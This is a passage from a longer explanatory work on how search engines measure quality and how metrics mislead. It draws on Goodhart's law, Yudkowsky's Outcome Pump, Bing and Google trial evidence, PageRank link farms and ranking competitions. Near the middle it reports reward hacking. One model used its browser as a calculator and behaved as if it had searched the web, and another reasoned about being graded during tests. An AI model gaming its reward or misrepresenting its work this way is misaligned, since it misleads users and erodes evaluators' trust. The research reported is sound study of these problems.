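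Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagined a device that grants wishes without magic or a mind. The Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) contains a small time machine that can reset time and let events run again. The user sets how likely a reset is after each outcome. Suppose the chance of a reset is 99% if a coin lands heads and 1% if it lands tails. Out of 200 tosses, about 100 land heads and 99 of those are reset, which leaves one. About 100 land tails and only one is reset, which leaves 99. The odds were even and are now 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The pump changes the odds without touching the coin, by filtering outcomes much as engineers filter versions of a search engine when they optimise it.

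Now suppose your mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so you give it her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could keep adding exceptions, but you would be trying to judge in advance every possible way she could leave the building. Normally you don't need such a list, because you imagine a plan's outcome and reject the plan if she ends up dead.

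The pump also has a Regret Button and is almost certain to reset any future in which the user presses it. This safeguard fails when, after the explosion, a burning beam crushes the user before he can reach the button, and the pump gives that outcome a very good score. A search company that judges its success by a low number of complaints has the same problem on a smaller scale, because complaints also fall when people give up complaining or never find out that an answer was wrong.

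Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". This is persuasive for a device that can select any physically possible future, but much less so for a program that can only order existing pages, since no ordering of pages can blow up a building. His essay allows for this exception by treating genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent as a separate case.

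In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay, complaining that people were presenting it as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, had once claimed that superintelligent machines would find it very hard to understand or predict human values. He called this false and pointed out that the pump isn't an AI. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that could describe them in full. In his larger argument, this complexity matters for the goals people would have to give a machine, not for what it could understand. Joe illustrates the difference, because it understood exactly whom Laurine was looking for. Whether real machines would understand a wish so well is part of the dispute over how much they should do on their own.

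| Machine or spell | Goal | Question for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Joe, in Leinster | Answer everyone's questions | Whom does the answer affect besides the asker, and what else stops if we turn the system off? |
| Herbie, in "Liar!" | Never harm a human being | Does the score rise when people merely like the answer? |
| Predict-O-Matic | Predict accurately | Would this have come true if nobody had read it? |
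| The earring, in Scott | Make the wearer happy | What can regular users still do without the system? |
| The recipe writer, in Lightspeed | Rank high and sell ingredients | How many of the recorded visits come from people? |
| The apprentice's broom | Fetch water | How much is enough, and who can stop it? |
| The monkey's paw | Get £200 | By what route could the result arrive? |
| The Outcome Pump, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | Move the mother away from the building | Which bad outcomes would leave nobody able to complain? |

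### The author chooses the ending

Leinster made up the 54 robberies and could have chosen any number, including none, so the figure is not evidence of how many robberies a real machine would cause. Yudkowsky himself objected more generally to this kind of inference in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), published on 16 October of that year according to *Seq rerun the logical fallacy of generalizing*.

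Yudkowsky's main complaint is that stories don't assign probabilities to events. A character may be ignorant, but the author has to decide what happens next. To show how odd a story with probabilities would be, he writes a scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%. Authors also choose events that entertain. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct without warning. That ending may be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it would be less entertaining.

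People who know that a film is invented can still reason from it as if it were history. Yudkowsky writes that when someone mentions a very intelligent machine, somebody else asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He once caught himself making the same mistake. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and didn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character had never existed.

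He also argues that a detailed plot is one of an enormous number of possibilities, and that most of the work is finding a reason to consider that one at all. People who start by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped this work. He thinks the worst effect of borrowed stories is that they stop people from using their own imaginations.

As an argument about likelihood, this is hard to rebut. A designer cannot use any of the stories in the table to estimate how often something will go wrong, or how badly. Even the mood is the author's choice: Leinster wrote a comedy and Jacobs a horror story, and a designer who had read only Jacobs might worry more than the facts justified.

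But a designer can use a story to test a general claim, even if the events in the story are unlikely. Suppose she claims that any system which answers everyone's questions correctly will leave everyone better off. One possible counterexample, however rare, is enough to refute this, and Laurine's search for the narrator is one. It shows that the goal is incomplete, but not whether harm is likely. Yudkowsky used a story this way himself. Soon after warning people about fictional evidence, he invented the Outcome Pump to show what a wish had left out, without predicting that anyone would build one.

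The case does have to be possible, and much of what happens in these stories isn't. A fair test is to remove the impossible parts and see whether the gap in the goal remains. No known poison kills only blondes, but people do ask how to hurt someone. Without the magic, the earring becomes a very good adviser whose users get out of practice at making decisions. That is believable, but whether it happens with search engines is a question for research. Without the time machine, "far from the building" still doesn't mean "safe". The recipe pages are the most realistic example, since they require only a program that copies whatever ranks well.

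Stories still give designers a lopsided list of side effects. The physiotherapy clinic's slow loss of visitors would make a poor plot, so designers are unlikely to find a case like it in science fiction. They would do better to write their own list before turning to the stories, which also addresses Yudkowsky's worry about borrowed imagination.

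## Choosing a measure of good results

The machines in those stories mostly had goals stated in words, but a search team choosing between two versions of its engine needs a number. It could use grades from trained raters, clicks, time on page, queries per user, return visits, survey answers, or scores from another computer model. All of these usually go up when results improve, but any of them can also go up when results get worse. The team should know how that can happen before it tries to raise one of them.

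### Grades from trained raters

The most direct method is to pay people to grade pages. A rater sees the query "knee hurts after running" and gives each page a grade from 0 (useless) to 3 (exactly right). The team then combines the grades into one score for the whole list. Good pages should come first, so lower positions count for less. The usual formula is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

DCG = the sum, over all positions i, of (grade at position i) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

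For the first four positions the divisors are 1, 1.585, 2 and 2.322. Suppose the engine lists a blog post (grade 1), the physiotherapy clinic's page (3), a shop that sells knee braces (0) and a hospital guide (2). The score is 1 + 1.89 + 0 + 0.86 = 3.75. The best possible order is clinic, hospital, blog, shop, which scores 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.76. The list therefore gets 3.75 / 4.76, or 79%, of the best possible score. Dividing by the best possible score lets the team compare queries that have many good pages with queries that have few.

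The choice of discount affects the score. Google's rater score, IS, covers the top five positions with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, according to *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), slides from an antitrust trial where Oard was an expert witness for the US government. With those weights, the same list would get only 69% of the best order's score, even with the same grades from raters.

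Raters read the page, which is a big advantage. They can mark down an alarming article about cartilage surgery however many people click on it, and before anyone outside the company sees the new version. But they aren't the person who searched, so they don't know about the woman's race. Google staff also wrote in internal documents, quoted by Oard, that raters "may not understand technical queries" and can't judge how popular something is.

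Raters also tend to undervalue fresh pages. Google's example was the query "nice pictures". People who type it usually want attractive photographs, but on the day of an attack in Nice, France, they wanted news. A rater who didn't know the date of the query could give full marks to a page of sunsets. If raters grade pages one at a time, five near-copies of the clinic's advice will outscore a more varied list that covers other causes of knee pain.

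These gaps matter more when a system is trained on rater grades. Oard listed six parts of Google's ranking system that learn partly from these grades, and he accused Google of "teaching to the test" when it used the same kind of grades to show how far it was ahead of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. His job was to rebut Google's expert, Edward Fox, so he had reason to stress the point, but the descriptions of the six parts came from Fox's own slides. It is harder to judge how much of Google's lead this explains. Google's engineers also warned about the score: "IS4 is an approximation of user utility-- treat it as such."

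### What searchers do, and what they tell a survey

Clicks are free to collect, number in the millions each day, and come from people with a real need. But the earlier examples showed that alarming titles attract clicks, and that a correct answer at the top of the page makes a click unnecessary.

A measure can also mislead because of errors in counting. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a case at Microsoft, where a team added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code made the service slightly slower, and so a little worse, yet the number of recorded clicks went up. People were clicking about as much as before, but more of their clicks were being recorded. The browser reports each click by sending a small message to the server, and some messages are lost if the next page opens too soon. The delay gave more of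 them time to arrive.

Time on page helps weed out clicks that people immediately regret, so the thirty-second rule looked sensible. But the measure would count the twenty-five minutes the woman spent reading about surgery as a great success. According to an internal Google slide deck, a long look "might mean" that somebody found an information box interesting. It might also mean that the box was hard to understand.

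A survey can collect information that isn't in any log, such as whether the woman found out if she could run. But few people answer surveys, and most of those who do answer before they have tested the advice. The survey score also rises when dissatisfied people leave, just as the percentage of correct answers rose when people with hard questions gave up. An engine trained on people's approval may also learn to flatter them, as Herbie did.

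### A bug that improved Bing's numbers

Queries per user and revenue per user can both rise when search results get worse, although they look like solid business measures. Two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives were a larger share of all search-engine queries and more revenue per search. When a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

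People who got bad results tried again with different words, which added queries. The advertisements hadn't got any worse, so they compared better with the results around them, and more people clicked on them. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while and then loses customers. They point out that if the company had been guided by these short-term figures, it would have made its results worse on purpose.

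To find out where the extra queries came from, they split the monthly total into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In a hypothetical month, 1,000 users have ten sessions each and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If poor results raise the average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises by 10% to 22,000.

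The experimenters decide how many people see each version, so a worse engine can't reduce the number of users during an experiment. It can reduce sessions per user, but only slowly, because people need time to notice the decline and try another engine. If sessions per user later fell from ten to eight, the total would drop to 17,600, well below its starting value. By then the experiment might be over and the new version in use everywhere.

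A good engine should raise sessions per user and lower queries per session, because people who find their answer quickly don't need to ask again. A target for total queries treats a rise in either measure as equally good. Lowering queries per session isn't a safe target by itself either, because people also stop searching when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues would reduce it only if people complete their task, which search logs don't show directly.

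Microsoft chose sessions per user as the key measure for Bing, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. This is probably the best measure that a log can supply, but a bad answer can sometimes raise it. If a woman searches for advice about her knee, gives up and tries again two hours later, her searches count as two sessions, while a good first answer would have led to only one.

The number of sessions per user also hardly ever changes. Kohavi reports in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that most Bing experiments had an effect on it close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A team under pressure to show progress will be tempted to use a measure that changes more, such as clicks.

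Bing used revenue as only one part of its measure of good results. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu) describes a combined score that weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other components, so it partly serves as a guardrail measure. Amazon had no such protection when it tested pop-up advertisements. According to Linden (2012), who worked there, the pop-ups won their tests because they brought in more money in the very short term. They stayed for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and its own long-term revenue.

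### Query growth at Google

Google's managers argued over the same number seven years after Bing's engineers published their warning. The managers' emails became public through *United States v. Google*, a lawsuit about the payments that Google makes to companies such as Apple to be the default search engine on their devices. The trial also produced a good deal of evidence on how to measure search quality.

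For 2019, Google planned a company-wide goal of increasing commercial queries, which people type when they want to buy something, by 2%. In a February 2019 thread, which the Justice Department released as Gomes (2023), Shashi Thakur of the search team explained why he found this goal awkward. His team was trying to help people finish their tasks more efficiently, which can reduce queries in the short term, although he expected it to bring people back in the long term.

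Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. Each store is a task, each product a shopper looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an advertisement. His team wanted people to return to the mall often and get through each store quickly. He wrote that the team couldn't fine-tune the number of queries "unless we abandon work on efficient journeys".

Nick Fox proposed counting only the changes that added queries and ignoring those that removed them. Thakur objected that both kinds of change affected the same user of the same product, so they worked against each other. Under Fox's rule, the team could have met its target in a year when total queries fell.

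The figure disappeared from the company's published goals because another employee feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations, not because of Thakur's argument. Thakur still expected to need an internal goal that included query growth, and suggested the team might count tasks and queries per daily user.

Ben Gomes, then head of search, thought his team was "getting too close to the money" and worried that "growth is all we are thinking about". He still called it good to aspire to more queries and more users. He was willing to have his team investigate lost queries but not help with lost revenue.

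When two Google executives declared a "code yellow" over weak search revenue, the first of the three causes they listed was that query growth had fallen well behind forecast. In May, in a thread released as Google (2023), the executive Jerry Dischler asked what set of opportunities would "get us the queries back". Starting from the target, he wanted to choose the opportunities that would reach it with the least negative impact. The Justice Department was interested because more queries can mean more revenue, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

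Gomes himself pointed out that a search engine could get more queries by switching off its spelling correction, because everyone who made a typing mistake would have to search twice. He also testified that Google wouldn't do this, according to Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse*. That headline goes beyond what the February emails show. In the emails, managers recognised that the query count conflicted with good service and disagreed about what to do, but there is no sign in them of anyone making the results worse to get more queries.

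The trial also revealed an experiment in which Google deliberately lowered its search quality. For about three months in 2020, it weakened some large parts of its ranking system, enough to lose one IS point. By comparison, Pandu Nayak, a vice president for search, testified that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Search revenue fell by between 0.66% and 0.99% during the experiment, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024).

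The judge, Amit Mehta, concluded that Google could make its product significantly worse without losing much revenue. The law firm Jenner & Block explains in *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* that he treated this as evidence of monopoly power. It is also evidence that revenue can barely change when quality falls a lot. Revenue fell slightly at Google and rose sharply at Bing, so a designer can't rely on even the direction of the change to tell whether quality has improved.

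Nayak reasonably cautioned that a much larger drop in quality might drive away far more people, so the loss of users shouldn't be assumed to be proportional to the drop. Three months may also be too short for people to change their habits. But if most of Google's users stay when results get worse, return visits will be a weaker measure of quality there than at Bing, whose users could easily switch to Google.

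The case is still in the courts. Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive deals, but he let it keep paying for default placement and didn't make it sell its Chrome browser. Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case* reported that the government and most of the states have appealed against the remedies. Google is trying to overturn the whole ruling.

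The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. By late May Google hadn't yet had to hand over any data, because a technical committee was still working out the terms, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google's latest argument is that competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (5 October 2026). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins, the 2020 experiment will matter less legally, but its figures will be just as useful to designers.

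### Why harder optimisation widens the gap

A measure can mislead even without a bug or a profit motive. Some error in the measure is enough if the engineers pick whatever scores highest.

Suppose every page has a true quality, and the measure is that quality plus a random error:

measure = quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The engine compares 1,000 pages and picks the one with the highest measure.

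The truly best of 1,000 pages has an expected quality of about 3.24 standard deviations. The measure varies more than quality because it also contains the error. Its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so its highest value among 1,000 pages is about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a score. The page with the highest score therefore has an expected quality of only about 2.29.

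| Pages compared | Highest measure | True quality of that page | Quality of the truly best page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As the engine searches more pages, the winning page's score overstates its true quality by a larger amount, from 1.09 with ten pages to 3.44 with a million. The winner also falls further behind the best page available. But the winner's true quality keeps rising, so with errors like these the engineers still do better by searching more, even though the page they get will be worse than its score led them to expect.

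The team can also reduce the error by having four raters grade each page independently and averaging their grades. This halves the error's standard deviation, and the page with the highest average grade out of 1,000 then has an expected quality of 2.90. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the raters share, such as not knowing what had happened in Nice that day.

All this assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, under which enormous errors practically never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are rare but do occur, like billionaires in a list of people's wealth. We can imitate this roughly by keeping the same errors as before and adding 20 to the score of one page in 200, to represent a trick that some pages use. Ten pages will usually include no such page, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.0. A thousand pages will include about five, which take the top places.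 The winner is then the highest-scoring of those five, and its expected quality is lower, at about 0.8, even though the engine has searched a hundred times as many pages.

The problem is even worse when the error in the scores has a truly heavy tail. Some tricks add 20 to a page's score and some add 200, and the page with the biggest boost ranks first whatever its quality. If only the error has a heavy tail, the top page's expected quality falls towards the average of all pages as the engine compares more of them. But most of the very highest scores would belong to excellent pages if quality had the heavier tail. A team should therefore look at its largest errors before optimising hard, because an average error hides them.

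Bing's engineers apply Twyman's law, the rule that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. If an experiment appears to raise sessions per user by 2%, the result is eight standard deviations from the usual one, and Kohavi would first look for a mistake.

Random error is only one reason why a measure can diverge from its goal. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They call the effect in the table regressional, meaning that selecting for high scores also selects for random errors that raise the score.

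In an extremal effect, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. People may well spend three minutes on a good page about knees and ten seconds on a bad one, but a page that keeps them for twenty-five minutes is not necessarily better than the one that keeps them for three.

The causal kind occurs when the measure and the goal tend to rise together, but raising the measure doesn't bring about the goal. Satisfied people come back more often, so a company might try to increase return visits by sending everybody a daily reminder to search. The reminders would bring more visits without making anyone more satisfied. The remaining kind, adversarial, involves other people with their own aims, such as the website owners who began collecting links once they knew that search engines counted them.

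Real cases often combine these problems, and the labels are most useful for ruling out remedies that won't work. For example, adding more raters reduces random error but doesn't stop people from buying links to raise a page's ranking.

### When another model gives the score

An answer engine makes measurement harder, because there may be no list of results to grade or clicks to count. People can't read millions of answers, so engineers often use a second model to score them. This model is cheap to run, processes the full text of each answer, and can grade a new version of the engine overnight. But it learned to score from examples, and if the good answers among them tended to be long and full of citations, it may also give a high score to a long answer whose citations don't support it.

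In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when engineers optimise heavily for such a score. A reward model predicts how much people would like an answer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on a sample of its scores. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, either by picking the highest-scoring of many answers or by further training, and scored the results with the large model.

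The imitator's score went on rising. The large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the large model's score roughly followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The number α describes how much the early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the imitator's mistakes offset that benefit. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true score peaks at 1.0 when the engine picks the best of about 150 answers, and falls to about 0.6 when it picks the best of 100,000. Larger imitators did better, as did those that had learned from more grades.

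Quality never fell in the calculation with normal errors, so the imitators' errors must have followed a different distribution, one that allows quality to fall. Still, these were small models by today's standards, and the "true" judge was itself a model. The experiment established the shape of the curve under controlled conditions, but not how often a finished product would score higher on its measure without giving better results.

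When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in 2025, the model developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator and then behaving as if it had searched the web. The company's researchers call this calculator hacking. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, class it as reward hacking, the usual term for a model gaming the measure used to train it. In late 2025, OpenAI attributed the habit to a training fault that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The designers presumably wanted the model to look things up, which usually involves opening the browser. Browser use is far easier to count, but a model could earn a reward based on it by doing a sum there.

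The habit was rare but hard to predict. For a later model, GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses before looking at the measurements from real use. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, or about one response in 2,800. They attribute most of the difference to a test setup that didn't match the real product closely enough. Such a response would mislead somebody asking about her knee, because she would think the model had checked.

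Some models also reason about how they are overseen or graded, a behaviour that Gao and colleagues' experiment didn't examine. Williams and colleagues found such reasoning in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's real conversations, but in 76% of its runs on tests for reward hacking. A good score on these tests may therefore reflect how the model behaves when it is thinking about the test.

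## Working out how writers and websites will respond

A team can test a new ranking on a year of logged searches and still misjudge how well it will work, because the people who wrote the pages in those logs hadn't yet reacted to it. Once it goes live, some of them will see which pages rank first and rewrite their own in response. Researchers call everyone who writes these pages publishers, including newspapers, shops and physiotherapy clinics.

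A designer can trace their reaction on paper. For each thing the ranking rewards, she asks:

1. Who controls it?
2. What is the cheapest way to get more of it?
3. What would a publisher cut or neglect in order to do that?
4. What would the web look like if every competitor did the same?

*The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (Schneier and Donath, 2024) reports that when a rumour spread that Google counted time on page, writers padded their articles and made readers click several times to reach what they wanted. It suggests this may be why online recipes open with pages of reminiscence. Because a rumour was enough to change what writers did, publishers can react to a rule that the engine doesn't use. Once every recipe is padded, none ranks higher as a result, but readers still have to scroll further.

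### PageRank and the link farm

Links looked much safer than keywords, because a publisher can't easily make other people link to her. Sergey Brin and Larry Page gave the formula for PageRank in 1998:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, and C is the number of links going out of each, so a page divides its influence among all the pages it links to. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, represents a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. A page's score reflects how often that reader would land on it. Because each score depends on other scores, the program starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

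A page that nobody links to gets the base value, 0.15. Suppose eight running clubs link to the clinic, and each club's page has a score of 1 and ten outgoing links. The clinic scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 8 × 0.1 = 0.83.

Now a shop selling knee braces sets up 100 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to the shop. Each page has the base value of 0.15, so the shop scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.9. That is 86 times the base value and about 15 times the clinic's score, even though nobody has recommended the shop. This arrangement is called a link farm. The calculation ignores the shop's own outgoing links. If the shop links only to those 100 pages, their scores rise, which raises the shop's score to about 46.5, or 310 times the base value.

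Asking the four questions would have made this predictable. Anyone who can make pages can make links, and pages cost almost nothing. Schneier and Donath describe how scammers then built link farms and filled comment sections with links to their own sites.

Brin and Page had considered manipulation, and noted that giving the starting value only to a chosen group of pages would make the system very hard to mislead. The 100 farm pages would then have nothing to pass on. But somebody would have to choose the group, and a new clinic's page would also score zero if no chosen page led to it.

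### Links followed quality until they paid

In 2010 Alexandros Marinos, a computer scientist, argued that Google was "paperclipping" the web. The word comes from a thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. Marinos made the milder claim that Google's ranking was changing the content of the web in a way that almost nobody wanted.

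Marinos argued that before Google, people linked to a page because they liked it, so a search engine could infer a page's quality from its links. Google then made links valuable, and website owners started producing them regardless of quality. Marinos compared this to an experiment with herring gull chicks, which peck at their mother's beak to get fed. They peck even harder at a long red stick with painted stripes, because they respond to a few simple features and the stick has more of them than the mother does.

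This is an example of Goodhart's law, but Marinos added a point about the whole population of pages, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose one page in ten is good, and that 80% of good pages and 5% of bad ones have many links. Out of 1,000 pages, 80 good ones and 45 bad ones have many links, so a well-linked page has a 64% chance of being good. When owners of bad pages learn to build links, and 40% of bad pages have many, the chance falls to 18%. If junk then becomes so profitable that only one page in twenty is good, the chance falls to under 10%, even though the good pages themselves haven't changed.

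Advertising made junk pages profitable. Marinos described pages informative enough to attract searchers but not to satisfy them, so that they would leave by clicking an advertisement. He reported that one company, Demand Media, paid writers about $5 an article and expected them to research and write five an hour. Manipulators also had an advantage because they could spend hours on a page that the search engine had to judge almost instantly.

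One commenter, who worked at Google but not on search, replied that Google also has logs of what searchers do. Because searchers control what goes into these logs, Google can use them to spot manipulation afterwards and to test whether a change would have caught it. Marinos agreed that the logs were good data for popular queries, but asked what would stop spammers from faking innocent-looking searches for rare ones. The commenter expected Google to catch most of these spammers, and thought the rest would be drawn to easier tricks.

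The reply is partly right, because a link farm can't make real people happy with a brace shop. But publishers still influence what searchers do, for example by writing alarming titles that attract clicks, so using logs instead of links as the measure reduces publishers' control without eliminating it.

Marinos also underestimated what the engine could do. He thought only aggressive delisting would deal with the content factories, but in February 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality sites. The change noticeably affected about 12% of American queries, and Demand Media lost much of its search traffic as a result. Marinos was right that publishers would respond to whatever came next. He preferred many local rankings to one central one.

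### When ordering by relevance leaves questions unanswered

Publishers can also damage the web without cheating. Most search methods are based on the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. It ranks pages by their probability of being relevant to the query. For a fixed collection of pages, no other order serves searchers better if they all want the same thing and one page's usefulness doesn't depend on another's. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017) that another order can serve searchers better once publishers adapt their pages to the ranking.

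In their example, two thirds of queries are about one topic, say knees, and one third are about another, say hips. The websites could belong to two clinics, with one page each. Only the top result counts, and a clinic earns whatever value its readers get.

If both clinics write about knees, each comes first for half of the knee queries, or a third of all queries. Neither would gain by switching to hips, because that would also bring in a third. They may therefore both stay with knees, leaving questions about hips unanswered. Readers would then get a total value of 0.67 when they could have had 1. The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst stable outcome, and here it is 1.5. If a page can cover only one topic and both clinics write equally well, no ranking rule can lower that figure for this mix of queries.

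A clinic could also write a page that covers both topics. Readers would have to search it for the part they need, so we assume it is worth 0.9 to them. Under the principle, a page devoted to knees always ranks above the mixed page for a knee query. If the other clinic writes only about knees, the mixed page comes first only for hip queries and earns 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30, less than the 0.33 the clinic could earn by deleting the material on hips.

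Ben Basat and colleagues propose breaking the principle occasionally. On a knee query, their rule puts the mixed page first with probability 1 − 3c/(2(1 + c)), where c is the value of a mixed page. If c is 0.9, the mixed page comes first about 29% of the time.

| | Strict order of relevance | Mixed page sometimes first |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' total, both pages on knees only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Readers' total, one knee page and one mixed page | 0.97 | 0.95 |
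| What the clinic with the mixed page earns | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| What it would earn by deleting the hips | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under the new rule, writers do better if they keep the material on hips, and even the worst stable outcome gives readers about 0.91. But if nobody changes their pages, the new rule makes readers slightly worse off, as the second row shows, because some people asking about knees get the mixed page first. A team that compared the two rules on last year's pages would therefore reject the new one, even though it is better for readers once writers respond.

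The random element doesn't always help. If a mixed page is worth a third or less to readers, no rule can do better on this mix of queries, because nobody has much reason to write such a page. But the principle can also fail when every page covers one topic, if the authors differ in skill. Suppose a hospital's page would be worth 1 on knees or 0.98 on hips, while the clinic's would be worth 0.97 on knees and almost nothing on hips. The hospital writes about knees and always beats the clinic. Readers get about 1, but they would get 1.95 if the hospital wrote about hips and the clinic about knees. If the search engine tossed a coin between knee pages of similar quality, the hospital would switch to hips.

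These proofs generously assume that the engine knows exactly how relevant each page is and that publishers do well only when readers do. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, concede that the second assumption is plainly false in practice. They illustrate the worry with a page that covers a common topic and one that appears nowhere else in the collection. To rank higher on the common topic, the author removes the other to make the page more focused. The collection then loses its only information on the removed topic, through an edit that no spam filter would flag.

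### Students competing for first place

It is hard to tell from the live web whether real authors behave like this, because everything changes at once and only the search companies have the logs. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues instead ran a competition on their own course, reported in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017). Fifty-two students competed over 31 queries for eight rounds, usually five to a query. Each wrote a plain text of up to 150 words and could revise it after seeing the previous round's ranking and everyone's texts. The students didn't know how the ranking program worked, but they earned course marks for ranking high.

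Students whose texts lost copied the winning texts. Texts that lost at least four rounds before winning grew steadily more like the earlier winners on the features the researchers tracked, such as how many of the query's words they used, whether they had started above or below the winner on that feature. Students didn't need to know which features the program measured, because imitating the top-ranked text changed those features too.

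Losing authors have good reason to copy the winner. If they assume that each feature has one best level and know only who won, they minimise their maximum possible regret by moving towards the winner, while the winner does best to change nothing. The real program was more complicated, but the students behaved as if these assumptions held. Raifer and colleagues could then use a few measures of how each text had changed to predict which previous losers would take first place. Their best predictor classified 88% of texts correctly, whereas calling every text a loser would have been right for 75%.

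A course with marks at stake is very different from the web. Copying won even though the program penalised keyword stuffing, ranked exact duplicates last, and rewarded students for moving away from the sample text they all started with. But the students had no business to run and no information of their own that they wanted to publish, so a clinic might be slower to delete its paragraph on hips.

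*Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) looked for the same pattern outside the classroom, using old versions of highly ranked web pages from the Internet Archive. Some of the changes to these pages matched changes the students had made. This is encouraging for the theory but weak evidence about causes, since people rewrite web pages for many reasons.

Copying also spreads mistakes. An author who can see only the order of the results doesn't know what made the top page rank first, so she may copy its false claims too. Kurland and Tennenholtz worry that a highly ranked piece of fake news could influence many later pages this way. The competition also may not settle into a stable arrangement that designers can inspect. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) uses game theory to prove that there may be no such arrangement when authors compete over several queries at once.

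Language models make ranking competitions much cheaper to run. *CSP* (2025) is a simulator in which models act as the competing authors. In an earlier study, models given only a few examples did about as well as human authors at promoting a text in a single round. *RLRF* (2025) trained models on feedback from the ranker, and these outperformed the earlier models. Designers can therefore use artificial authors to find weaknesses in a ranking rule before human authors exploit them, though the owner of the brace shop can use the same training.

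### Does search keep new pages obscure?

All these authors at least had a place in the ranking. A new page might never get one, because people can't link to a page they haven't found, and an engine that ranks by links won't show it to them.

In *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* (2004), Junghoo Cho and Sourashis Roy compared the links to pages on 154 websites over seven months. The most-linked 20% of pages gained about 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. In their model, a good new page took more than 60 times as long to become known if people found pages only through an engine that ranked by popularity as it did if they browsed from link to link.

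Santo Fortunato and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion two years later, in *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias*. They compared the visits websites received with the links pointing to them. A site with ten times as many links as another should get about ten times the visits if people followed links at random, and about 63 times if everyone relied on an engine that ranked by popularity. In the data it got only about six times as many, so search seemed to be spreading visits more evenly across sites.

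The proposed explanation is that people search for different things. A famous health site may rank first for "knee pain", but a small clinic can rank first for "knee pain after first 10k on cobbles" because few pages match. A model in which everyone sees the same list of popular pages does not account for these differences.

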